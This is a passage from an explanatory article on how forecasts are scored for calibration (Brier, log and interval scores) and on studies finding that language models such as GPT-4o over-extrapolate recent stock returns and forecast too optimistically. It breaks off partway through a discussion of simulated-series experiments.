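# How language models project beyond their evidence, and how calibrated forecasting is measured

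## What makes a projection unwarranted, and how forecasts are scored

An unwarranted projection is a claim about what will happen, or what will hold in new cases, that is firmer or broader than the evidence available at the time supports. Large language models are computer programs that predict text, and most people encounter them as chat assistants. These models often make unwarranted projections when people ask whether a share price will keep rising, when a war will end, or whether a treatment that worked in one trial will work for everyone.

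Meteorologists and statisticians developed ways to measure much of this long before language models existed, largely using rain forecasts, and researchers now apply the same methods to models. By mid-2026, the best forecasting systems matched superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments) on standard questions, but ordinary model output could still make claims that went far beyond the evidence.

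### Ways of claiming too much

A forecaster may over-extrapolate, which means treating recent changes as more persistent than they are. For example, a company whose sales have risen for three months may plan for them to rise at the same pace for a year. A forecaster may also give a reasonable central estimate but too narrow a range. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time is claiming knowledge they don't have. Other forecasts are consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, such as a builder's finishing dates that are always too early.

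Overgeneralisation is stating a finding for more people, places or times than the study covered. For example, a trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged men at one hospital, and a summary might then say "the drug lowers blood pressure". That sentence also covers women, old people and patients at other hospitals, none of whom were in the trial. Such claims usually have no date or probability, so a scoring formula can't be applied to them. Someone has to compare the scope of the claim with the scope of the study.

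In all of these cases, a claim is judged by what the forecaster could have known when making it. If someone announces that a fair coin will certainly land heads, the projection is unwarranted even if the coin does land heads. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which presents a set of forecasting questions for language models, likewise calls absolute certainty about a future event undesirable even when the prediction proves correct.

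The opposite mistake is to treat one miss as a refutation. Suppose a reader thinks the right probability for some event was either 70% or 40%, and considers the two equally likely. The event doesn't happen. A miss had a 30% chance if 70% was right and a 60% chance if 40% was right, so the odds move only to two to one in favour of the lower figure. If the choice had been between 99% and 40%, the same miss would have moved the odds to sixty to one, which is why a single miss can discredit a near-certain forecast but not a moderate one. Moderate forecasts have to be judged in groups, by their calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

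### A trend that mostly fades

Over-extrapolation is easiest to see in a series of numbers with a known rule behind it. Take a series with an average of 0 whose latest value is 10. Its persistence, written ρ, is the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period:

next value = average + ρ × (latest value − average) + shock

The shock is unpredictable noise that averages zero. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 10, the forecast of the next value with the smallest average squared error is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.7 would forecast 0.7 × 10 = 7.

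The difference between the two forecasts shrinks further into the future, but their ratio grows. Two periods ahead, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, while the mistaken forecaster predicts 4.9, about twelve times as much. Three periods ahead, the correct forecast is 0.08 and the mistaken one is 3.4.

The error shows up only as a pattern over many periods, because a large shock can carry the next value to 7. This forecaster overshoots by half of the latest deviation, so its forecasts are too high after high values and too low after low ones. Over a long stretch these mistakes cancel and the average error is about zero, so a check for optimism or pessimism would not detect them. Language models asked to forecast stock returns have extended recent gains and losses in much the same way.

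The hit rate of a forecaster's ranges can reveal an error without identifying its cause. Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, so that the correct 80% interval after the value of 10 runs from −3.1 to 7.1. The over-extrapolating forecaster's interval has the right width but is centred too high, running from 1.9 to 12.1, and it contains the outcome 51% of the time. A second forecaster, who correctly centres the interval on 2 but believes the shocks are half their real size, gives an interval from −0.6 to 4.6, which contains the outcome 48% of the time. Their hit rates are almost the same, but the first forecaster needs a lower estimate of persistence and the second needs a wider interval.

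A forecast of 7 would be exactly right for a series with a persistence of 0.7, but real persistence has to be estimated from data. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert fitted the rule above to European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 and got a persistence of 0.55 around an average of 19°C. He scored the rule on the same few summers he used to fit it. After a summer one degree warmer than average, the fitted rule forecasts that the next will be a little over half a degree warmer than average. Some of the 0.55 is probably the warming trend rather than carry-over from one year to the next, since Siegert chose the rule partly to deal with the trend. Even a sensible estimate of persistence can therefore combine a trend with carry-over, which would extrapolate differently.

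### A score that honest forecasters cannot improve by exaggerating

Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that verification schemes distorted the forecasts. A forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for which that effort is wasted. In today's form, for events that either happen or don't, code the outcome y as 1 or 0, call the stated probability q, and average the squared differences:

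Brier score = average of (q − y)²

The modern Brier score runs from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 1, for forecasts that were certain and wrong every time. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern score. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, or 0.095 on the modern one.

To see why exaggeration doesn't pay, suppose that the forecaster believes the event has probability p and considers stating some other number q. The expected score is

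p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This expands to p − 2pq + q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the event's unpredictability. The other term is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability, q, and actual belief, p. Its minimum is zero, when q = p.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If every other report gives a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between q and y. Under that score, a forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) when reporting 70%, but only 0.30 when reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Accuracy, the share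 of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, has a milder defect. It treats 51% and 99% as the same call, so it neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration.

Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the report version of their 2007 journal article of the same title, organizes the general theory and includes a test that shows how much the choice of score can matter. The test used 16,015 records of two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions, and the spread among the runs represented the uncertainty. The typical spread was 2.13 millibars, too small for a typical error of 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a range of factors to find which factor gave the best result under each score. The best factor was between 1.62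 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper ones, which depend only on how much probability the forecast placed at or near the outcome. Tuning the system on the improper scores would have nearly eliminated a spread that was already too small.

The log score gave the highest of the four good factors, 2.41. For a single event, its penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't (Gneiting and Raftery write it as a reward, with the sign reversed). It is also strictly proper, because the expected penalty, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has its minimum at q = p. It differs from the Brier score at the extremes. If a forecast gives 80% to an event that fails to happen, the Brier penalty is 0.64 and the log penalty is 1.6. At 99%, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6. At 100%, the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1 and the log penalty is infinite. In the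 pressure data, the five runs sometimes agreed closely and were wrong together, and a handful of such cases is enough to make the log score favour wider ranges. This is useful when false certainty could be ruinous, but in an average over a few hundred questions, one blunder can outweigh all the other forecasts.

### Taking the Brier score apart

A Brier score alone doesn't show what to fix. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three parts, which a small example can illustrate. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to five events, three of which happen, and 0.2 to five others, one of which happens. Seven of the ten forecasts are on the right side of 0.5 and miss by 0.2, and the other three miss by 0.8, so the score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22.

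Calibration error compares each stated probability with what happened in its group. The 0.8 group came in at 0.6 and the 0.2 group at 0.2, so the average squared gap is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0² = 0.02. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and statisticians call it resolution. It compares each group's frequency with the overall frequency, here 4 in 10: ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, how often events of the kind happen, and equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination lowers the score and the other two raise it:

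0.22 = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24

Siegert gives a simpler way to read the parts. Replacing the forecaster's numbers with the frequencies that followed them, 0.6 and 0.2, lowers the score by 0.02 to 0.20, and this reduction is the calibration error. Replacing every forecast with the base rate gives a score of 0.24. The difference of 0.04 between that score and 0.20 is the discrimination.

Machine-learning papers usually report calibration through a different number, expected calibration error or ECE. It comes from sorting the forecasts into bins by stated probability, taking the absolute gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. In the example it is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Here are five forecasters facing the same ten events:

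| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0725 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2725 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who says 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any particular event. That forecaster's score of 0.24 is worse than the original forecaster's 0.22, even though the original forecaster is miscalibrated. Calibration alone is therefore not skill, and ECE, which measures only calibration, would rank these two in the wrong order. ECE would also give the original forecaster the same score as someone who answers 0.5 to everything. The row with 0.95 and 0.05 shows why overconfidence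 matters in practice. That forecaster sorts the events as well as the original one, but the probabilities are so extreme that the score is worse than that of always forecasting the base rate.

Ten events are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. A forecaster whose 0.8 was exactly right would still see three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. Larger samples have the same problem. Replacing forecasts with the frequencies that followed them uses knowledge of the outcomes, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split calculated from a sample is too optimistic about the score that recalibration (adjusting the probabilities using past results) could reach. When nearly every forecast is a different number, the forecasts have to be grouped into bins, and then, as Siegert explains, Murphy's three parts no longer add up exactly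 to the score.

Brier had already found overconfidence in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where it rained on only half of the occasions given a probability of 0.80 or more. He advised adjusting the probability scale. He also noted that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

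Language models allow a cleaner demonstration because their forecasts can be adjusted after they are made. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, for probabilities on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, all of which resolved after the model's training data ended. They then applied Platt scaling, which passes every probability through one S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted on earlier questions. The adjusted forecasts were less confident, and ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. But the forecasts were no better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, stayed at 0.723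 because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the probabilities.

### Whose base rate, and which questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Forty per cent of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 0.4 for every question, without reading any of them, would have scored 0.24, as in the example. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, which is only slightly better.

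The other four models scored much worse, but those results may be unreliable. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and, separately, for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability under 50% only once in 300 questions, but 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right. If it had answered "yes" nearly every time, as those probabilities imply, it would have been right about 40% of the time. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". If so, its Brier score of 0.433 mostly reflects a misread instruction, and Nel's finding that extended reasoning made calibration worse depends on that score. Any study of stated confidence has to establish what each probability refers to before scoring it.

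Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable either. The Brier score's uncertainty term is 0.24 when the base rate is 40% but under 0.05 when it is 5%, so a score of 0.10 would be excellent on the first set and very poor on the second. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. The usual remedy is a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a reference forecast, often the base rate. Skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, though for the Brier score the benefit of gaming becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

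The choice of reference can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is. Siegert scored a seasonal climate model's forecasts of European summers with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions over a number and is measured here in degrees. The model's discrimination was worth 0.079 degrees against the long-run average, but 0.043 against the simple persistence rule with its 0.55. Nearly half of the apparent skill was therefore available to anyone who knew last summer's temperature. The same suspicion is warranted whenever a forecaster, human or model, beats an average on a series with a trend.

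### Scoring a range

Hit rates measure the calibration of ranges, and they are as incomplete as calibration is for probabilities. A forecaster could reach a hit rate of exactly 80% by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, multiplied by ten for an 80% interval and by forty for a 95% interval. In this form, lower scores are better.

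They tested the score on a simulated series in which both the expected next value and the size of the shocks depend on the latest value. Three methods each produced 100,000 intervals meant to hold 95% of outcomes, and all three came within a tenth of a percentage point of that target. The first used the correct distribution given the latest value and had an average score of 9.55, where lower is better. The second ignored the latest value and gave the same wide range every time, like the forecaster who always says 0.4, and it averaged 16.09. The third was built to have the smallest average width, and it did, but it scored worse than the first, at 10.64, because its range shrank to a single point exactly when the shocks were largest.

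The interval score also distinguishes the two forecasters in the trend example, whose hit rates were similar, at 51% and 48%. The expected score is 14.0 for the correct interval, 17.7 for the forecaster who believes the shocks are half their real size, and 25.7 for the one who takes a persistence of 0.2 to be 0.7. The last score is much worse because the range is misplaced, so the misses are nearly all on one side and tend to be large.

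### Declining to answer

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Refusing to predict, or saying that many outcomes are possible, doesn't make a cautious model calibrated, because neither response includes a probability. "Prices could rise" also contains no probability, and no outcome would count against it.

Refusals can also distort the scores of the forecasts that remain. In the ten-event example, suppose the forecaster answers only the five questions given 0.2 and declines the rest. The Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.16, even though no forecast got better. A fair comparison has to assign forecasts to the declined questions, for example the base rate of 0.4. Three of those five events happened, so their average score is 0.28, and the score over all ten returns to 0.22.

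Brier advised a forecaster with no skill to state the climatological probability, which is the long-run frequency for that place and season. This is still a forecast, though a modest one. The equivalent in the trend example is to ignore the latest value and forecast 0, the average. If the true persistence is 0.2, that forecast is 2 too low, and the forecast of 7 is 5 too high. Beyond the error from unavoidable noise, ignoring the trend adds 4 to the squared error and over-extrapolating it adds 25.

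## Stock return forecasts that extend recent gains and losses

Weekly stock returns show almost no persistence. Last week's best performers are about as likely to do badly this week as last week's worst, so a forecaster has little reason to extend recent gains and losses. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used records of people's forecasts of these returns to compare people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

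### Ranking ten unnamed stocks

The human forecasts came from Forcerank, a website that ran weekly contests until 2018. In each contest, about twelve people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the following week. Chen and colleagues took 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017 and had GPT-4o rank the stocks in each one, using a grid of their returns over the previous 12 weeks. The grid left out names and dates because a model that recognised a stock might recall what happened next instead of forecasting it.

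A regression then showed which past weeks drove the rankings. It finds the weights that best reproduce the forecasts from the past returns:

forecast rank = constant + β₀ × (latest week's return) + β₁ × (return one week earlier) + … + β₁₁ × (return eleven weeks earlier) + error

The best rank is 10 and the worst is 1, so a positive weight means that a higher return in that week went with a better place in the ranking. The same regression on the actual returns of the following week shows which weights would have been right. These are the results for the four most recent weeks:

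| Past return | Human rankings | GPT-4o's rankings | Actual next-week return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 12.62 | 38.84 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| One week earlier | 2.31 | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| Two weeks earlier | 2.18 | 1.92 | −3.90 |
| Three weeks earlier | 2.58 | 0.87 (not significant) | −2.80 |

If one stock beat another by 10 percentage points in the latest week and they were otherwise equal, GPT-4o ranked it nearly four places higher, while the human rankings put it a little over one place higher. The last column covers returns instead of ranks. A stock that did 10 points better one week earlier went on to return about 0.3 points less.

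The actual weights are negative for three of the four weeks, meaning that part of a gain in those weeks tended to reverse, whereas positive weights would be correct if returns tended to continue in the same direction. Finance researchers have known about such short-term reversals since at least 1990. A forecaster who used that knowledge would have predicted slightly lower returns after those gains, but GPT-4o predicted higher ones.

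The reversals are weak, though, and the latest week's return, which influenced GPT-4o's forecasts most, had no clear relation to the next week's. Returns from five and six weeks earlier even had positive weights, and all twelve weeks together explained only 1.1% of the variation in next-week returns. GPT-4o therefore erred mainly by treating a nearly useless predictor as decisive, and less by forecasting against the known pattern of reversals.

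The consequences for an investor were correspondingly small. Chen and colleagues tested whether the stocks that GPT-4o ranked higher went on to do worse. After adjusting for company size and other characteristics, each place higher in the ranking was associated with a daily return 0.41 basis points lower (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4o saw 24 weeks of returns instead of 12, the difference was 0.78 basis points, which was barely statistically significant.

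A second regression used the stocks' past ranks instead of their past returns, which puts everything on one scale. GPT-4o had more or less sorted the stocks by last week's return. The weight on the latest week was 0.91 for GPT-4o, and the past ranks explained 84% of the variation in its rankings. The weight on the latest week was 0.30 for people and −0.02 for the actual ranks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

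These results show which numbers GPT-4o relied on and in which direction, but not how large a difference it expected. A forecaster with nothing but last week's returns to go on would submit the same ranking whether they thought 1% or 90% of last week's lead would carry over, so the 0.91 doesn't measure how much persistence GPT-4o expected. GPT-4o also gave a confidence for each ranking, averaging 0.73, but the question didn't define what counted as a correct ranking. Adjusting the forecasts for that confidence didn't make them more accurate.

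### What the model shares with people

The correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and the human ones was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The overlap seems to come entirely from both following recent performance. Once the regression included the stocks' past ranks, the human rankings no longer helped predict the model's.

GPT-4o weighted the latest week's return three times as heavily as the human participants did, but this doesn't show that it was three times as prone to extrapolate. The participants knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the grid. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings and 4% in the human ones. Because each ranking had only ten places, anything else that affected a human ranking reduced the influence that past returns could have on it.

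People and GPT-4o also differed in how they weighted gains and losses. In the human rankings, the latest week's losses had a weight of 16.71 and its gains 9.50. Losses from any of the 12 weeks lowered a stock's ranking, while gains raised it only if they came from the latest week. GPT-4o gave the latest week's gains slightly more weight than that week's losses, 41.11 against 36.07. It resembled people only in the older weeks, where losses counted more often than gains. If GPT-4o had simply copied investors' habits, it should also have shown their stronger reaction to bad news.

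### Does the pattern hold up?

Even with the names removed, information about the outcomes may reach the model, for example through its training data. To address this problem, known as leakage, Chen and colleagues created new contests from stocks in the same industry, some before and some after GPT-4o's training data ended in December 2023. The weight on the latest week was 23.3 in the earlier contests and 25.6 in the later ones. Memory of the outcomes can't explain this weight, since it was just as large in contests held after the training data ended.

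The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same return data labeled as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The weight on the latest figure was 39.49, almost the same as when the data were labeled as returns. The right amount of extrapolation should depend on the label, because an analyst would expect share prices and cash flows to behave differently, but GPT-4o extrapolated about equally in both cases.

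The evidence from price charts is weaker. When GPT-4o ranked the stocks from images of their daily prices, it still favoured recent winners: the weights on past returns were again positive and mostly declined with age, starting at 6.29, 5.00 and 3.73. But past returns explained only 2.4% of the variation in the rankings, compared with 35% for the grid.

In another test, GPT-4o received the last 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and predicted whether the American market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. Chen and colleagues coded these answers as 1, −1 and 0. The weight on the latest month was 9.17, so a return 10 percentage points higher that month raised the answer by about 0.9, nearly the full distance from "flat" to "rise". None of the 12 monthly returns had a detectable relation to what the market did next. Three other models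 showed similar patterns, with latest-month weights of 8.94 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.64 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.04 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-4o also answered the same question about simulated returns, because the true persistence of real returns can always be disputed. The simulated persistence ranged from −0.9, where good and bad months tend to alternate, to 0.9, where they come in long runs. At 0.9, a month one point above average implies that the next six months together will be about 4.2 points above average. At −0.9, it implies that they will be about 0.2 points below. A forecaster who noticed the difference would therefore switch from a positive weight to a slightly negative one, but GPT-4o's weight only fell from 6.6 to 5.9.

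Chen and colleagues point out that this makes over-extrapolation worst in the least persistent series, as psychologists have found with people. Any forecaster who reacted identically to every series would show the same pattern, so it needn't mean that the model and people form their forecasts in a similar way.

### Optimistic forecasts with too little upside

Chen and colleagues ran a separate test to get ranges, which rankings and up-or-down answers don't provide. They picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks in each, giving 500 stock-months. For each one, they gave GPT-4o five to ten years of the stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% prediction interval. The model gave usable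 answers for 485 of the 500.

The model's expected return averaged 2.00% a month, compared with an average of 1.38% in the data it had just seen and 1.12% in the month that followed. The gap between the forecast and the historical average is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the forecast and the outcome is less certain. Its p-value is 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if the forecasts had no bias. Single-month returns are so noisy that 500 of them are too few to rule out chance. The first version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), used 10,000 stock-months and found nearly the same gap, with a forecast of 2.2% against an outcome of 1.15%, which was clearly significant. The later version used fewer stock-months to save money.

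Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative, so part of the optimism comes from how rarely the model predicted a loss. The optimism became extreme over longer periods. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o answered 4.11% on average. At that rate, an investment would grow to about 125 times its original value in ten years, compared with about five times at the historical rate of 1.38% a month.

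GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained the outcome 69.3% of the time. Intervals using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the historical data would have contained it 78.0% of the time. Returns fell below the lower end of the model's intervals 11.4% of the time and above the upper end 19.3% of the time, when both should have been 10%. The average lower end, −10.8%, almost matched the historical −10.7%, but the average upper end was 10.3%, well short of the historical 14.1%. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, and the model's intervals left too little room for them. The upper end therefore needs more widening than the lower end, which was already about right.

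It is hard to establish how narrow the intervals are. In the 2024 version they contained 76.9% of outcomes, against 79.0% for the historical percentiles, a shortfall of about 2 percentage points rather than 9. Because stocks tend to rise and fall together, 500 stock-months from only 50 months provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, and a few unusual months could change the hit rate a lot. The error is in the same direction in both versions, but it looks mild in the larger sample.

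Both results are much better than the human result that Chen and colleagues cite, from a survey in which chief financial officers' 80% intervals contained the outcome 36% of the time. However, the officers were forecasting the whole market, and they were not given ten years of returns to read the ranges from.

GPT-4o's optimism also depended on how the data was presented, so it's hard to call the model optimistic about stocks in general. It forecast returns above the historical average when shown bar charts of monthly returns, but below the average when shown line charts of prices drawn from the same data. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, nearly three times the optimism in the main test. In an earlier experiment, people did the opposite and made more optimistic forecasts from price charts.

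### Asking the model to do better

Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the question about the whole market. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the weight on the latest month only slightly, from 9.17 to 9.06. Telling it to choose an appropriate model for the data lowered the weight to 7.61, and telling it to avoid human biases raised it to 9.65.

The most effective addition was much more specific. They gave GPT-4o a 2014 paper by Greenwood and Shleifer on investors' expectations and had it rewrite the question based on it. The new version included a warning that investors expect recent trends to continue and that such expectations predict returns poorly, along with an instruction to consider whether the pattern might reverse. The weight fell by about 30%, to 6.21. Most of the effect remained, even though this prompt nearly gave away the answer.

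The weight on the latest month understates the effect of the instruction to avoid human biases. The sum of the weights for all twelve months falls from 40.2 to 32.7 with that instruction and to 30.7 with the specific warning. The general instruction mostly reduced the model's reaction to older months, so its answers depended less on past returns overall but more heavily on the latest month.

Similar additions barely improved the ranges. The best of them raised the share of outcomes inside the 80% interval from 69.3% to 71.9%, and the expected returns remained between 0.56 and 0.87 percentage points above the historical average. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o divide 100 points among nine possible ranges of returns, but this method, which reduces optimism in people, didn't make the model's forecasts less optimistic.

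### Where the habit might come from

GPT-4o can explain extrapolation bias well and summarise the research on reversals when asked. Chen and colleagues think it extrapolates anyway because its training text includes so many people who do. Financial journalism and investors' forums constantly treat a rising price as a reason to expect further rises, and a model trained to predict such text would learn to do the same. When asked to justify its market forecasts, GPT-4o mostly cited recent positive returns and "upward momentum", as market commentary does.

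*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) proposes a second possible source of this extrapolation. After the initial training on text, developers train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If those people expect trends to continue, they may prefer answers that extend them.

Both explanations are plausible, and the similarity between models from three companies is consistent with both, since they all learned from much the same kind of text. But neither paper tests where the extrapolation comes from. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without financial commentary, or to compare a model's forecasts before and after the training on human judgements. The models' justifications are also weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that didn't influence its forecast.

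A model asked to rank ten rows of numbers may just sort them by the last column. This simpler explanation would account for the 0.91, why it makes little difference whether the numbers are returns or cash flows, and why the model doesn't respond more strongly to losses, as people do. It wouldn't account for the optimism or the missing upside. There may be several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

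### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model. The newest model in the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered only the question about the whole market. Gao and colleagues have since run the closest replication, using Qwen3-32B, a smaller 2025 model whose parameters anyone can download. It forecast the monthly returns of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024, again from twelve past returns without names or dates.

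Qwen3 gave its forecasts as returns, which avoids the difficulty with rankings. All twelve weights were positive, and the weight on last month's return was 0.394. If a stock's return last month was 10 percentage points higher, the model forecast a return about 4 points higher for the next month. The weight directly measures how much of a gain the model expected to carry over, and 0.394 is far too high for stock returns. Telling Qwen3 that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" raised the weight to 0.430. A paragraph defining extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it lowered the weight to 0.234, a somewhat larger reduction than the best prompt achieved with GPT-4o. Only fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, made the weight negative.

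Green, who co-wrote the GPT-4o paper, also thinks that prompts won't be enough. He argued in a January 2026 talk that the remedy has to change the model itself, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*. Results with newer models suggest that prompts don't work reliably. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) tested prompts that explained how rising prices can drive further rises and then collapse. They helped Gemini 3 Pro consistently, GPT-5 only when it saw a longer history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inconsistently. The explanation helped Claude recognise that a market was overvalued but not judge when it would turn, so it forecast falls too early.

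*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) tested six other models and found that in five of them, the recent price trend affected forecasts more than news of unexpectedly high or low profits did. The test measured only what the models relied on, not whether that reliance made their forecasts worse.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI trading agents also expected higher returns after recent gains. Their forecasts put a weight on the latest return of 0.121 for the current period and 0.608 for the following ten, which the paper interprets as agents expecting short trends to last. If the second figure refers to the total return over ten periods, it comes to about 0.06 per period, which would mean the agents expected the trend to weaken.

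Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested models from 2026 that could look up prices, indicators and news before forecasting the returns of S&P 500 stocks between one day and six months ahead. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains in 69% to 70% of the 396 tasks, but only 51% of the returns were positive. The optimism seen in GPT-4o therefore appears in much newer models with far more information. The size of the gap is less dependable, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the earlier evidence pointed towards the actual outcome.

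They also report that the models' predicted moves were too small, typically about 0.4 times the size of the actual ones. This does not rule out over-extrapolation, because a good forecast of something so noisy should be much smaller than the typical outcome, and even forecasts 0.4 times the size of the actual moves could be too large. Suppose a stock has a 52% chance of rising 5% and a 48% chance of falling 5%. Its expected return is 0.2%, a twenty-fifth of the actual move. In this test, a forecast in the wrong direction scores zero, and one in the right direction scores higher the closer it is to the size of the actual move. A forecast of 0.2% would therefore score about 0.04 on average, and a forecast of 5% would score 0.52. This score is improper in the sense that Gneiting and Raftery warned about, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

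None of these 2026 papers repeats the regression on past returns with the newest models. Someone could run it on Guo and colleagues' forecasts, since those are numerical and the past prices are known, but a fair version would have to include the tasks that the screening removed.

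## Simulated series that measure over-extrapolation, and fine-tuning that reduces it

Researchers who simulate a series choose the rule that generates it, so they can calculate the best possible forecast, which they can't do for real stock returns. The numbers are also new, so a model can't have memorized them in training. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used such series to study how people forecast, and two groups of researchers have since given language models the same task.

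The series follow the rule from the earlier trend example, with an average of 0 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) described the main experiment in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, an earlier version of the article. Each of 207 people saw a chart of 40 past values from a series whose persistence was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and then saw the actual next value.

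The instructions called the series only a "stable random process", so participants had to judge its persistence from the chart. Forty values are enough to do this, since an ordinary regression on them came close to the best forecast. Participants earned points for accuracy, and the best forecasts would have earned about 2,800. People averaged 2,004, according to the article's *Internet Appendix*.

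### Two measures of overreaction

One way to measure overreaction is to regress the forecasts on the latest value:

forecast = constant + perceived persistence × latest value + error

If perceived persistence is higher than true persistence, forecasts react too strongly to the latest value. People perceived a persistence of 0.45 when the true value was 0, 0.62 when it was 0.2, 0.77 when it was 0.4, 0.85 when it was 0.6, and 0.91 when it was 0.8. Their perception was about right when the true value was 1. People therefore noticed that some series were more persistent than others, but they adjusted too little.

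The other measure uses the fact that participants forecast each value twice, first from two periods away and then from one. The change between the two forecasts is the revision:

outcome − later forecast = a + b × (later forecast − earlier forecast) + error

A negative b means that after forecasters raise their forecast, the outcome tends to fall short of it, so they raised it too far. Suppose the true persistence is 0.2, a forecaster believes it is 0.7, and the series goes from 0 to 10. The forecast rises from 0 to 7, a revision of +7. The outcome will be 2 on average, 5 below the forecast. If the series instead falls from 0 to −10, both signs flip, so the error is still opposite in sign to the revision.

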